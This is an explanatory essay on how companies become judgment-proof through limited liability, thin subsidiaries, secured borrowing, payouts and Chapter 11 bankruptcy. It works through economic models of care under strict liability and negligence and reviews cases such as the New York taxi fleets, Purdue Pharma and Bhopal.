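# How companies avoid paying for mass harm: judgment-proofing, limited liability and bankruptcy

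## Why a company can owe more than it can be made to pay

Judgment-proofing means arranging a company's assets, debts or corporate structure so that people who win damages against it cannot collect them. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. This matters most when one product or accident injures thousands of people. The rules below are those of US law because the best-known cases are American. Those cases involve the asbestos manufacturers, Johnson & Johnson's talc business, and Purdue Pharma, which sold the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Most judgment-proofing methods are lawful, several are old, and they have serious defenders. The same problem arises with any actor that can do more damage than it could pay for, which may include the developers of advanced AI.

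### What a tort claim is for

A tort is an act or omission that harms a person or property and for which the victim can sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law has at least three purposes: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. Compensation and deterrence both depend on awards being paid. A victim who can't collect an award is left with the medical bills, and a company that expects awards against it to go unpaid has less reason to spend on safety.

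Two rules decide when an injurer must pay. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than courts require. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Defective products are another important exception. Someone hurt by one need not prove that the seller was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give is that a business can often bear or insure the loss better than a customer can.

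Suppose a plant has a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $1 million of harm. A safety system costing $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 2 per cent, reducing expected harm from $100,000 to $20,000 a year. Under strict liability, the plant installs the system because its expected yearly cost is $50,000 with it and $100,000 without it. Under negligence, it also installs the system, because a court would otherwise find it careless, and it then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to run the plant at all. If the plant earns $40,000 a year before these costs, it makes $10,000 under negligence and loses $10,000 under strict liability. Only strict liability leads to the right decision, which is to close, because the neighbours' expected losses are part of the cost of running the plant.

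In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)* and the harm is *h*. The socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*, and both strict liability and negligence lead the injurer to choose it, provided the injurer can pay *h*.

That assumption is least safe in a mass tort, a wrong that injures many people who each have a claim, such as selling a toxic product. When A. H. Robins, the maker of an intrauterine contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield, went bankrupt in 1985, nearly 200,000 people filed claims, as Justice Kavanaugh recounts in his dissent in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024). Some products also injure people slowly, so a company may owe money to future claimants, people already exposed who have not yet fallen ill or sued. In 1991 the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman observed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate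 Torts* that new technology, better knowledge of hazards and changes in liability law had for the first time raised the prospect of tort claims larger than the net worth of even very big corporations.

### Limited liability

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose what they invested but do not owe its debts. An owner may be a person with a few shares, but the rule has its strongest effect when the owner is another company.

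Suppose a parent company worth $10 billion owns all the shares of a debt-free chemical subsidiary worth $50 million. A leak at the subsidiary's plant does $1 million of harm to each of 1,000 people, or $1 billion in total. The subsidiary is liable for all of it but has only $50 million, so it pays the victims 5 cents for each dollar of harm. The parent loses the $50 million its shares were worth and is still worth $9.95 billion. If the parent did nothing wrong itself, it owes the victims nothing. The victims, or whoever pays for their care, bear the other $950 million.

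The parent's own conduct matters because the threshold for holding it liable for what a subsidiary did is high, according to *United States* (2021), a guide to parent liability by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. A claimant must either persuade a court to pierce the veil, which means making owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability, or show that the parent committed a wrong of its own. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case under the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste, the Supreme Court held that a parent is directly liable if it operates the polluting facility, but not merely because it operates the subsidiary, as Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* explains. In 2007 the Illinois Supreme Court similarly held that a parent could be liable for its own negligence to the estates of two of its subsidiary's employees, in a case described in Law Journal Newsletters'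 *Parent Corporations and Their Subsidiaries' Liabilities* (2008). So a parent might have to pay the missing $950 million if its managers ran the chemical plant themselves, but would not have to if it kept its distance.

The usual argument for limited liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman report and dispute, is that companies could not raise capital efficiently without it. If shareholders owed a company's debts, anyone who bought a single share could lose their house because of managers they had never met. Nobody could sensibly own small stakes in a hundred companies. Defenders add that unlimited liability might not make companies safer, since scattered shareholders are poor monitors of risk, a point made in FindLaw's entry on limited liability. Schley, a legal scholar, goes further and calls limited liability a "phantom problem", arguing that if it did so much damage, we would see many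 uncompensated victims.

This is a fair challenge, and the Dalkon Shield bankruptcy supports it, because the plan provided for victims to recover in full. Purdue's bankruptcy is harder to reconcile with it. The plan offered individual victims between $3,500 and $48,000 before legal fees, with the top figure for the most dire cases, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* (2024). Counting victims this way is also a problem, since someone who settles for little because the defendant has little to give is still recorded as compensated.

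### Lenders, victims and the order of payment

A bank that lends to the chemical subsidiary knows that the parent is not liable for the loan. It can therefore charge more interest, take a mortgage on the plant, ask the owners to guarantee the debt personally, or refuse to lend. The bankruptcy scholar LoPucki points out in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that banks routinely demand such guarantees from the owners of closely held companies. Those owners must then repay the bank themselves if the company cannot, while their liability to the people the company injures remains limited.

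The victims of the leak are involuntary creditors, meaning that the subsidiary owes them money although they never chose to deal with it, set an interest rate or took a mortgage. A patient who received a Dalkon Shield did in a sense deal with its maker, but hardly on terms that reflected the maker's solvency. The standard defence of limited liability therefore works better for loans than for accidents. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, a leading defence of the rule, explain that creditors accept a lower return because shareholders' money goes first when a business fails. Accident victims made no such bargain. Millon, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, doubts that even contract creditors always get full value from their bargain.

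The FindLaw entry notes that victims may still benefit from lenders' caution, because a bank that restrains a reckless borrower also protects the people the borrower might harm. This benefit shrinks once the bank holds enough collateral to be sure of repayment.

Collateral matters because creditors collect from a bankrupt company in order of priority, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017). Secured creditors come first and take the proceeds of the property pledged to them. Certain favoured debts, including some taxes and wages, are paid next. General unsecured creditors follow. This group normally includes tort victims, who share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors in proportion to what each is owed. Shareholders receive nothing until all the others have been paid in full.

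Whether borrowing hurts the victims depends on where the borrowed money goes. The table shows this for the same subsidiary, which has $50 million of property and has caused $1 billion of harm. It leaves out legal costs and other creditors.

| What the subsidiary did before the leak | Assets at the time of the leak | Bank receives | Victims receive | Parent's net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed nothing | $50m | – | $50m (5 cents per dollar) | $50m |
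| Borrowed $40m against its property and kept the cash | $90m | $40m | $50m (5 cents) | $50m |
| Borrowed $40m against its property and paid it to the parent | $50m | $40m | $10m (1 cent) | $10m |

The plant, its tanks and its neighbours are unchanged in the last row. The parent would reach the same position by funding the business from the start with $10 million of its own and a $40 million secured loan. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that, for a given amount of capital in a firm, a higher share of debt leaves less for tort victims, including when the owner is also the lender.

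In *Jevic*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a leveraged buyout, a type of deal common in private equity. A buyer might pay a company's shareholders $50 million for it, using $10 million of its own money and borrowing the other $40 million, with the company's assets pledged as security for the loan. If the company then fails, assets that would have gone to its existing creditors go to the lender instead.

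Under the Bankruptcy Code, which Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) reproduces, a court can undo a transfer as fraudulent if the debtor made it with intent to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. A court can also undo a transfer without proof of intent if the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent, became insolvent as a result, or kept unreasonably little capital for its business. A court could therefore undo the $40 million payment to the parent if it thought $10 million was too little capital for a chemical plant. A payment made many years before the leak, while the accounts looked healthy, would be much harder to recover.

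### How Chapter 11 works

Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company reorganise its debts and keep operating. Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion in the Purdue case describes bankruptcy as a simple bargain in which an honest debtor that offers its creditors virtually all its assets can win release from its debts.

The argument for using bankruptcy in mass torts is that without it, the first victims to collect can leave nothing for the rest. In the chemical example, the first 50 victims to win and collect their judgments would take $1 million each, and the other 950 would get nothing. Sharing the same $50 million equally would give each of the 1,000 victims $50,000. Kavanaugh, whose dissent three other justices joined, calls the first outcome a race to the courthouse and argues that bankruptcy exists to prevent it. On this view, the company already has too little to pay everyone when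 it files, and the court's job is to divide what remains fairly. The argument is strong when the company really has made all its assets available to the victims.

According to U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the procedure begins when the company files a petition. Its property becomes an estate, and the existing managers usually stay in charge, now with a duty to act for the creditors. Filing also triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits and collection efforts against the company without a judge's order.

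Creditors then file their claims. They must submit a proof of claim to vote or receive a distribution if the company disputes their claim or its amount is not settled. This applies to most people with an injury case. Future claimants cannot easily do this because they have nothing to prove yet. For asbestos, Congress created the section 524(g) trust to pay them later.

For the first 120 days only the debtor may propose a plan, and the court can extend that period to as long as 18 months. The plan sorts creditors into classes and sets what each class will receive. A class accepts the plan if the creditors voting for it hold more than half of the claims voted and at least two-thirds of their total value. In Purdue's case fewer than 20 per cent of eligible creditors voted, although most of those who did supported the plan.

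Next the judge holds a hearing on whether to confirm the plan. The judge must find, among other things, that the plan is workable and that its proponents offered it in good faith. If the plan breaks the order of payment and a class that loses as a result objects, the judge cannot confirm it. Confirmation generally discharges the debts that arose before it, leaving creditors with what the plan promises them. The plan also binds creditors who voted against it, so a victim can no longer hold out for a full award. If the parties cannot agree on a plan, the judge may convert the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation or dismiss it. Dismissal ordinarily puts everyone back where they stood before the filing.

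### Too poor to pay, or arranged to be

A haulage firm with two lorries and a modest insurance policy hits a coach full of passengers and owes far more than it has, though nobody planned it. The parent that drew $40 million out of its chemical subsidiary may have ended up in a similar legal position on purpose. Economists often treat the two cases together. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, trace the phrase "judgment-proof problem" to a 1986 paper by Shavell on injurers with limited assets, and add that firms may also be able to organise themselves to shield assets they have. LoPucki's definition covers both cases, since it counts a debtor as judgment-proof if it has no wealth or holds its wealth in forms that creditors cannot reach.

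Victims recover the same few cents on the dollar whether a firm is merely poor or has deliberately put its assets out of reach. The difference matters a great deal when designing a remedy, because a firm that has already paid lawyers to shield its assets will probably reorganise itself to escape a new rule, while a merely poor firm will not.

A company's motive is often hard to determine, though. Companies form subsidiaries for tax reasons or to satisfy a foreign regulator, and they close when they lose business. Hansmann and Kraakman note that state law commonly lets creditors pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for three to five years, while some hazards stay hidden much longer. If an owner liquidates a factory in year ten and keeps the proceeds, and claims surface in year thirty, the owner may have been trying to avoid those claims or may only have wanted to retire.

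Assets move out of victims' reach in five main ways. A subsidiary with little capital does the dangerous work while its parent holds the wealth. In a spin-off, a company makes one of its businesses independent, and the injury claims can end up with whichever company is less able to pay them. Secured borrowing gives a lender the right to be paid first from property that victims would otherwise share. Payouts to owners remove cash before victims win judgments. The Sackler family, for example, took about $11 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2016 and, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, reduced its total assets by 75 per cent. Bankruptcy halts the lawsuits and replaces each victim's claim with a share in whatever the bankruptcy plan provides. Some corporate groups have tried to get this result by putting only the part of the business that holds the claims into bankruptcy.

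## What economic models predict when harm exceeds assets

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm only up to the amount the firm could lose. In Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that makes it liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes it liable for $30,000, because it loses $30,000 either way. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions of dollars in losses.

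### Care and activity under strict liability

As before, *x* is spending on care and *p(x)* the chance of an accident. Write *H* for the harm and *A* for the firm's assets. A strictly liable firm that looks only at expected costs chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

*x + p(x) · min(H, A)*

The last term is the smaller of the harm, *H*, and the firm's assets, *A*. A firm that can pay for all the harm stops spending on care where *1 + p′(x)H = 0*. Here *p′(x)* is the change in the chance of an accident from one more dollar of care, which is negative. The last dollar of care then prevents one dollar of expected harm, so this is also the best stopping point for society. A firm that cannot pay for all the harm stops where *1 + p′(x)A = 0*, when the last dollar reduces its own expected losses by one dollar.

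If an accident would cause $1 billion in harm, spending on safety is worthwhile for society until another dollar would cut the chance of an accident by only one in a billion. A firm that can lose only its $100 million in assets stops once another dollar would cut that chance by only one in 100 million. Each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the firm stops before it has spent enough. In Shavell's model, care rises with assets, and a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all.

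The same gap affects whether a firm runs a risky activity at all. If the activity brings in *b*, society gains from it only when *b* exceeds *x + p(x)H*, but the firm goes ahead whenever *b* exceeds the smaller amount *x + p(x)A*.

Suppose an accident would do $1,000 million of harm, and a safety programme costing $6 million a year would cut its yearly chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The programme is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. But a strictly liable firm with assets below $1,000 million can lose only what it has, so the programme saves it an expected 1 per cent of its assets a year. The firm buys the programme only if its assets exceed $600 million.

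Now suppose the activity earns $9 million a year before care and liability. It costs society $16 million a year with the programme ($6 million for care and $10 million in expected harm) and $20 million without it. Both figures exceed $9 million, so the activity should not run at all. But a strictly liable firm with $100 million in assets expects to lose only $2 million a year to accidents if it skips the programme. It therefore runs the activity without the programme and expects to make $7 million a year, while society is $11 million a year worse off. A larger award, such as one that includes punitive damages, would not change the firm's decision, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has.

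The firm has little reason to insure. Full cover at a fair price would cost $20 million a year, and nine-tenths of that premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, a firm that looks only at expected costs buys no cover, and one that dislikes risk buys it only once its assets pass a certain level. Governments can make insurance compulsory. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005), this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they cannot.

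### Why negligence holds up better, and where it does not

Under negligence, the firm chooses between paying $6 million for certain and facing a 2 per cent chance of losing all its assets. It buys the programme if those assets exceed $300 million, half the level required under strict liability. Shavell attributes this to a stronger incentive, since care removes liability altogether under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. In *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) explain the result in terms of subsidies. Insolvency subsidises the careless firm by letting it leave part of the harm unpaid, while negligence subsidises the careful firm by excusing it from paying for harm that occurs despite its care.

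This advantage concerns care, and it can reverse when the level of activity also matters. The table applies both rules to the activity that earns $9 million, with the yearly gain or loss to society in brackets.

| Firm's assets | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | Runs without the programme (–$11m) | Runs without the programme (–$11m) |
| $400m | Runs without the programme (–$11m) | Runs with the programme (–$7m) |
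| $500m | Does not run (0) | Runs with the programme (–$7m) |
| $1,000m | Does not run (0) | Runs with the programme (–$7m) |

If the firm has $400 million in assets, negligence works better. If it has $500 million, strict liability works better, even though the firm could pay for only half the harm, because its expected losses are enough to make it shut down. Under negligence, even a firm that could pay in full keeps operating, because a careful firm owes nothing for the harm it still causes. The case for negligence is therefore strongest when the activity is clearly worth having and the uncertainty is about how carefully firms will carry it out.

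The need to prove causation also reduces negligence's advantage over strict liability. Shavell's version of negligence makes a careless firm liable for every accident it has. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that in practice a careless firm may escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. That is true of half the accidents in the example, because the risk is 1 per cent even with the programme. If the firm could always prove which ones they were, carelessness would add only 1 percentage point to its chance of losing its assets, and the threshold would return to $600 million, the same as under strict liability. Few firms could prove it every time, so the real threshold probably lies between $600 million and the lower figure under Shavell's version.

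Courts might also get more care from a poor firm by setting a lower standard. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, show that a firm will give up on meeting the required standard if it is set too high for the firm's means. Suppose a firm has $200 million. Ignoring the $6 million programme costs it an expected $4 million a year, so it ignores it. A simpler programme costs $3 million and cuts the risk from 2 to 1.5 per cent. If courts accepted that as reasonable care, the firm would buy it. But setting lower standards for poorer firms rewards firms for looking poor, so the approach suits a haulier with two lorries much better than a group that can decide how much money each of its companies holds.

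According to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, a shortage of money to pay victims helps explain why negligence is tort law's default rule.

### When care uses up the assets at stake

Shavell assumes that taking care does not reduce a firm's assets, as when a driver pays more attention to the road. But many company safety measures cost money. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) showed that when care costs money, a strictly liable firm that might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much.

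A firm that expects an accident to take all its assets would lose the $6 million in an accident year even if it hadn't spent the money on the programme, so the spending leaves it worse off only in years without an accident. Miceli and Segerson describe this as a subsidy to care, because each dollar spent on care costs the firm an average of only *1 – p(x)* dollars, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. In the example, the programme's effective cost falls from $6 million to $5.94 million, and the threshold under strict liability falls from $600 million to $594 million.

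A firm whose assets are close to the harm it could cause can overspend on precaution. Suppose the programme costs $10.05 million, slightly more than the expected harm it prevents. Without it, a firm with exactly $1,000 million expects to lose $20 million a year. With it, the firm pays $10.05 million and faces a 1 per cent chance of losing its remaining $989.95 million, for an expected total of about $19.95 million, so it buys the programme. The overspending is tiny here and usually will be for rare disasters, because the subsidy per dollar spent is no larger than the chance of the accident, so Beard's result matters more where accidents are frequent.

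Economists disagree about which liability rule produces more care when spending on care reduces a firm's assets. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces the right level of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does, and in the example its threshold stays at $300 million. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reaches the opposite conclusion, but about a different rule. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, notes that MacMinn has in mind a form of negligence under which firms pay only for harm that their carelessness caused. The threshold under that form is $600 million, against $594 million for strict liability, so MacMinn's ranking is right for the rule he studies, but by only 1 per cent in this example. Which form of negligence courts apply matters far more than whether care comes out of the firm's assets.

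Friehe adds that people who dislike risk do not always become more careful as they grow richer. Someone with plenty of money can absorb a loss more easily and may do less to avoid it. In one of his calculations, where the harm is 10, people with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than people with 15.6 or more. This result probably fits the owner of a small business better than a public company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many firms.

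### Care that makes an accident smaller

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest consider precautions that reduce the harm from an accident without making it less likely, such as lifeboats on a ship. They find that a strictly liable firm takes either the full amount of such precautions or none. A small reduction in harm saves the firm nothing if the remaining harm still exceeds its assets.

Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is fixed at 2 per cent, but a containment system costing $6 million a year would cut the harm from $1,000 million to $400 million. The system would prevent $12 million of expected harm a year. A firm with $600 million could pay for the smaller accident in full, so with the system it would expect to spend $14 million a year, $6 million on the system and $8 million on damages. Without the system it would expect to lose only 2 per cent of its $600 million, or $12 million, so it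 leaves the system out and accepts the risk of bankruptcy. Under strict liability, a firm installs the system only if it has more than $700 million. Under negligence, $300 million is enough. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that negligence outperforms strict liability for every type of precaution they study.

A firm that can both prevent accidents and limit the harm they cause may spend too much on prevention and nothing on limiting harm. A shipowner who has decided against lifeboats has more to lose from a sinking, and so may buy better navigation equipment than the risk would justify if the ship had lifeboats.

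### Choosing to be judgment-proof

All these models predict how a firm with a fixed amount of wealth behaves. In practice, owners have considerable control over how much wealth a firm holds, and *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) builds its model around that choice.

Their main illustration is the oil industry's response to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which they describe as effectively removing the dollar limits on liability for spills. Refiners began to avoid taking legal ownership of oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil in transit, and take on the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back US shipments in vessels they owned or managed. Some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies with one ship each. Single-ship companies owned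 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. These figures are too far apart in time to establish how much of the increase the Act caused, but the refiners' behaviour is hard to explain except as a response to it.

Beard's result is also weaker if shareholders can choose how much money to leave in the company. Care is cheap for a firm only if the money spent on it would otherwise have stayed in the company, where victims could claim it. Van 't Veld et al. argue that shareholders would instead pay out spare cash as dividends, so each dollar spent on care would again cost them a full dollar. This argument applies to firms that have no debt and are run by their shareholders. Managers who like to keep a cash reserve would behave more as Beard assumes.

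When firms compete, liability may lead careless companies to replace careful ones. Van 't Veld and colleagues find that if large firms are no better than small ones at production or safety, only the smallest firms survive once the law imposes liability. A small firm has little to lose in a disaster, so its investors need less compensation for the risk and it can charge less. A large firm that expects to pay for its accidents cannot match that price.

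Large firms outcompete small ones instead if they are sufficiently better at preventing accidents. This is guaranteed if doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit of output, for the same safety spending per unit. Liability is then sure to improve welfare, provided the industry stays competitive. If the condition fails, the paper warns that liability may be a "high-stakes gamble".

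Van ’t Veld and colleagues call the evidence on that condition inconclusive. In the US primary metals industry, workers at plants with 50 to 99 employees once suffered injuries at almost 20 times the rate of workers at plants with 2,500 or more, but the condition would require a ratio of about 25. Injuries to single workers are also a poor guide to disasters that could bankrupt a firm.

Handing dangerous work to a contractor with no money can also backfire. *Liability and organizational choice*, a paper on when firms contract out risky activities, points out that a nearly insolvent contractor takes poor care, which creates further liability costs that may outweigh what the hiring firm saved. The strategy is safest for a company that can avoid liability for the contractor's accidents.

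### Debt as a shield, and the case against putting victims first

Owners who borrow against a plant and pay themselves the cash leave less for victims, as in the earlier example of the chemical subsidiary. Paying accident victims before lenders removes this reason to borrow, but it can also lead firms that borrow because they need the money to take less care.

The first safety programme costs $6 million and cuts the risk of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. In this example, the plant costs $900 million, and its owners put in $602 million and borrow the other $298 million from a bank. There is no ordinary interest, and an accident leaves the plant undamaged. If the bank is repaid before victims, it gets its money back even after an accident, so it asks for only $298 million. The owners would lose their $602 million in an accident, so cutting the risk by one percentage point saves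 them $6.02 million a year on average. This is more than the programme costs, so they buy it.

If victims rank first instead, they take the whole $900 million after an accident and the bank gets nothing. To break even, the bank must ask for about $301 million if no accident happens, even if it trusts the owners to buy the programme. That leaves the owners with $599 million to lose. The programme now saves them $5.99 million, which is less than it costs, so they drop it. The owners owe the extra interest only if there is no accident, so it makes avoiding one less valuable to them.

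The example is deliberately close to the threshold. When accidents are rare, the extra interest is small, so most firms would make the same decision under either order of payment. The argument also depends on the bank being unable to check what the owners do. A bank that could inspect the plant and make the programme a condition of the loan would have good reason to do so once its own money was at risk.

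Leaving banks ahead of victims has a more serious drawback, because the owners could borrow more than $298 million. They could borrow $850 million against the plant and pay themselves the additional $552 million. They would then have only $50 million left to lose, so they would drop the programme. Their expected yearly cost from care and accidents would fall from $12.02 million to $1 million, and after an accident the victims would share $50 million. If victims ranked first, the extra borrowing would gain the owners nothing, because the bank would charge them for the losses it was taking on.

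A capped priority avoids both problems by ranking loans ahead of victims up to a fixed limit and behind them beyond it. With a limit of $298 million, the owners can finance the plant cheaply, still have enough at stake to buy the programme, and gain nothing by borrowing more. Making the bank liable for whatever the plant cannot pay works less well. The bank would have to ask for about $302 million to cover that risk, which weakens the owners' incentive further.

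The limit is hard to set in practice because a chemical plant and a software company need different amounts of credit, and a limit generous enough for one would let the other borrow against nearly everything it owns. Victims may also prefer full priority even where it reduces safety. In the example, dropping the programme saves $6 million a year and adds $10 million of expected harm, a net loss to society of $4 million. But the victims' expected uncompensated loss falls from $3.98 million a year to $2 million, because they collect $900 million after an accident instead of $602 million. Anyone who thinks tort law exists mainly to compensate people could reasonably accept that trade.

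### What the models leave out

In these models, only the money a firm could lose restrains it, but real firms also answer to regulators. Shavell notes that direct safety regulation can require the right precautions however poor a firm is, as long as the regulator knows what they are. Regulation of this kind is less effective at preventing activities that should not happen at all. If a regulator ordered the firm with $100 million to buy the $6 million programme, the firm would pay for it, expect to lose another $1 million to accidents, and still make $2 million from an activity that costs society $7 million more than it earns. Shavell also mentions criminal penalties, which are costly to impose but can deter people who have little money to lose, because they threaten prison.

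A firm's owners may also have more at stake than its assets on paper. Van ’t Veld and colleagues measure a firm by its market value, which includes the profits that investors expect it to earn. If the $100 million firm had a good business worth another $550 million, its owners would have $650 million to lose and would buy the programme even under strict liability. Part of that value may depend on customers' trust, which a disaster can destroy. The victims don't receive the value the owners lose this way, so a valuable reputation can make a company more careful without making it more able to pay. Reputation gives little protection when the company was set up for a single project, or when the public does not know who owns it.

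A fatal accident can end a manager's career, but managers also tend to change jobs. If the risk of an accident is 2 per cent a year, a manager who skips the programme and leaves after five years has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident. If the manager's bonus depends on annual profit, the full $6 million saved each year counts towards it, but the possible loss of the company years later may not count at all, even if the company is rich enough to pay for all the harm.

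## Thin subsidiaries, spin-offs and sold-off hazards: the case record

Court cases are good evidence that a method of avoiding damages exists and of how judges respond to it, but poor evidence of how common it is. A victim who finds that the company at fault owns almost nothing will often settle for its insurance money, and a spin-off that survives for long enough may never come before a judge. The disputes that reach court are those someone thought worth fighting, so they probably overrepresent arrangements that failed.

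### Two cabs to a company

In New York in the 1960s, a businessman named Carlton held shares in ten companies that each owned two taxis. One of the taxis ran down a pedestrian, Walkovszky, and severely injured him. The taxi had $10,000 of liability insurance, the minimum that state law required, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. Apart from the insurance, the company at fault had only its two cabs, which were apparently mortgaged. The other 18 cabs belonged to the other nine companies. The city's code also seems to have put the medallions, the valuable city licences to run a cab, beyond creditors' reach.

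Walkovszky sued Carlton personally, and in 1966 New York's highest court rejected that claim five to two. The majority said that if the ten companies really ran as one business, a victim might be able to collect from all ten. To reach Carlton's own money, however, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was running the business as an individual and ignoring the companies altogether. Giving them very little capital was not enough. According to Casebriefs' *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, the majority thought that if $10,000 was too little insurance, the legislature should raise the minimum. Walkovszky then rewrote his complaint to fit the court's test, and in 1968 the courts allowed it to go ahead.

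Judge Keating, dissenting in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, wrote that the companies were deliberately undercapitalized from the start and that their owners continually drained out the income. He would have held active shareholders liable when a company serving the public had too little capital to cover accidents that were certain to happen. He made exceptions for companies that could not afford more insurance and for those that started with enough capital but later lost money. The majority's rule lets an owner who buys the required insurance predict his liability, which would be hard if it depended on a jury, because jurors looking back at a terrible injury will nearly always think the company had too little capital. But the rule works well only if legislators keep the required minimum of insurance up to date.

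Lawmakers were slow to act. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005), drawing on New York Times reporting, describes how owners of large New York fleets were still dividing them into companies with two or three medallions each in the 1990s. A medallion was then worth about $275,000, but owners borrowed so heavily against them that a victim who seized one usually found little value left. Some owners illegally borrowed more after a court had found them liable. A jury awarded $3.2 million to Edward Shalala, whom a 1992 accident left permanently disabled, and he settled for $132,000, about 4% of the award. Thomas Armstrong, a blind pencil seller, collected $10,000 of a $1 million award. After a public outcry, the city raised the insurance requirement, increased fines and made taxi licences easier to revoke, roughly thirty years after the 1966 majority had left the matter to lawmakers.

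### How often courts pierce the veil

Other states' courts are more willing than New York's to hold thin capital against an owner. In a passage that Keating quotes, California's Supreme Court said that owners are liable if they treat the company's assets as their own, hold themselves out as personally liable for its debts, or give it too little capital while taking an active part in running it. In that case, a girl had drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company that leased the pool and never had substantial assets. The court held one of the company's organisers personally liable. When the owner is a parent company, many courts look mainly at how far it dominated the subsidiary.

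The founding study, Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of reported cases. Matheson later put the figure at 32 per cent for 1990 to early 2008, and Oh at 49 per cent across 2,908 cases up to 2006, according to *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, a guide by the law firm FBT Gibbons. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) combined data from several studies and found no significant downward trend.

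Lawyers tend to settle or abandon clear cases, leaving judges with the close ones, so claimants may win a similar share whether the law is strict or lenient. *Bankruptcy Veil-Piercing* raises this objection to drawing conclusions from success rates. The figures above therefore do not mean that an accident victim has a two-in-five chance of holding the owner liable.

The comparison between kinds of owner is more useful, though it has the same weakness. Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) found that individual shareholders face a greater risk of piercing than corporate groups. Dignam and Oh's *Disregarding the Salomon Principle* (2018) found the same pattern in 213 British cases decided between 1885 and 2014, with lower success rates overall. In Thompson's data, courts pierced the veil in 237 of 637 cases involving corporate groups (37 per cent), and never reached the shareholders of a publicly traded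 company. Veil piercing is therefore a greater risk for the owner of a small firm than for a wealthy parent with a thin subsidiary, although only the parent could pay for a mass tort.

Scholars disagree about whether accident victims do better than lenders and suppliers at reaching a company's owners. Oh found that tort claims succeed more often than contract claims, while a study by Boyd and Hoffman, cited in *Bankruptcy Veil-Piercing*, found that creditors who chose to deal with the company do better. The effect of misconduct is clearer. Oh found that fraud claims succeed most often. Gevurtz, in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil*, examined more than 300 decisions against owners and judged that in about three-quarters of them the court could reasonably have found that the owners deceived creditors or siphoned off assets. This suggests that judges don't pierce at random,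 and that a parent can avoid most of the risk of liability by keeping honest books and leaving the subsidiary's money alone, even if it gave the subsidiary very little to begin with.

### Bhopal

A victim does not need to pierce the corporate veil if they can show that the parent company itself did wrong, a route that *Bestfoods* left open. India's government tried both arguments after gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal on the night of 2 December 1984, killing thousands of people and injuring hundreds of thousands. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American chemical company Union Carbide held a 50.9 per cent stake.

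India took over the victims' claims by statute and sued the parent, Union Carbide, in New York. In 1986 a federal judge sent the case to India, on condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts, and the government then claimed more than $3 billion. Earlier that year Union Carbide had fought off a takeover by borrowing heavily to buy back more than half its shares, which left less for claimants. A court in Bhopal barred the company from disposing of assets until it promised to keep $3 billion in assets free of other creditors' claims.

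In 1988 an Indian appeal court ordered Union Carbide to make an interim payment of about $190 million, reasoning that the parent had controlled its subsidiary. The company appealed, and in February 1989 the Supreme Court of India approved a $470 million settlement of all the claims. The parent paid about $425 million and the subsidiary paid the rest. No court gave a final ruling on whether the parent was liable.

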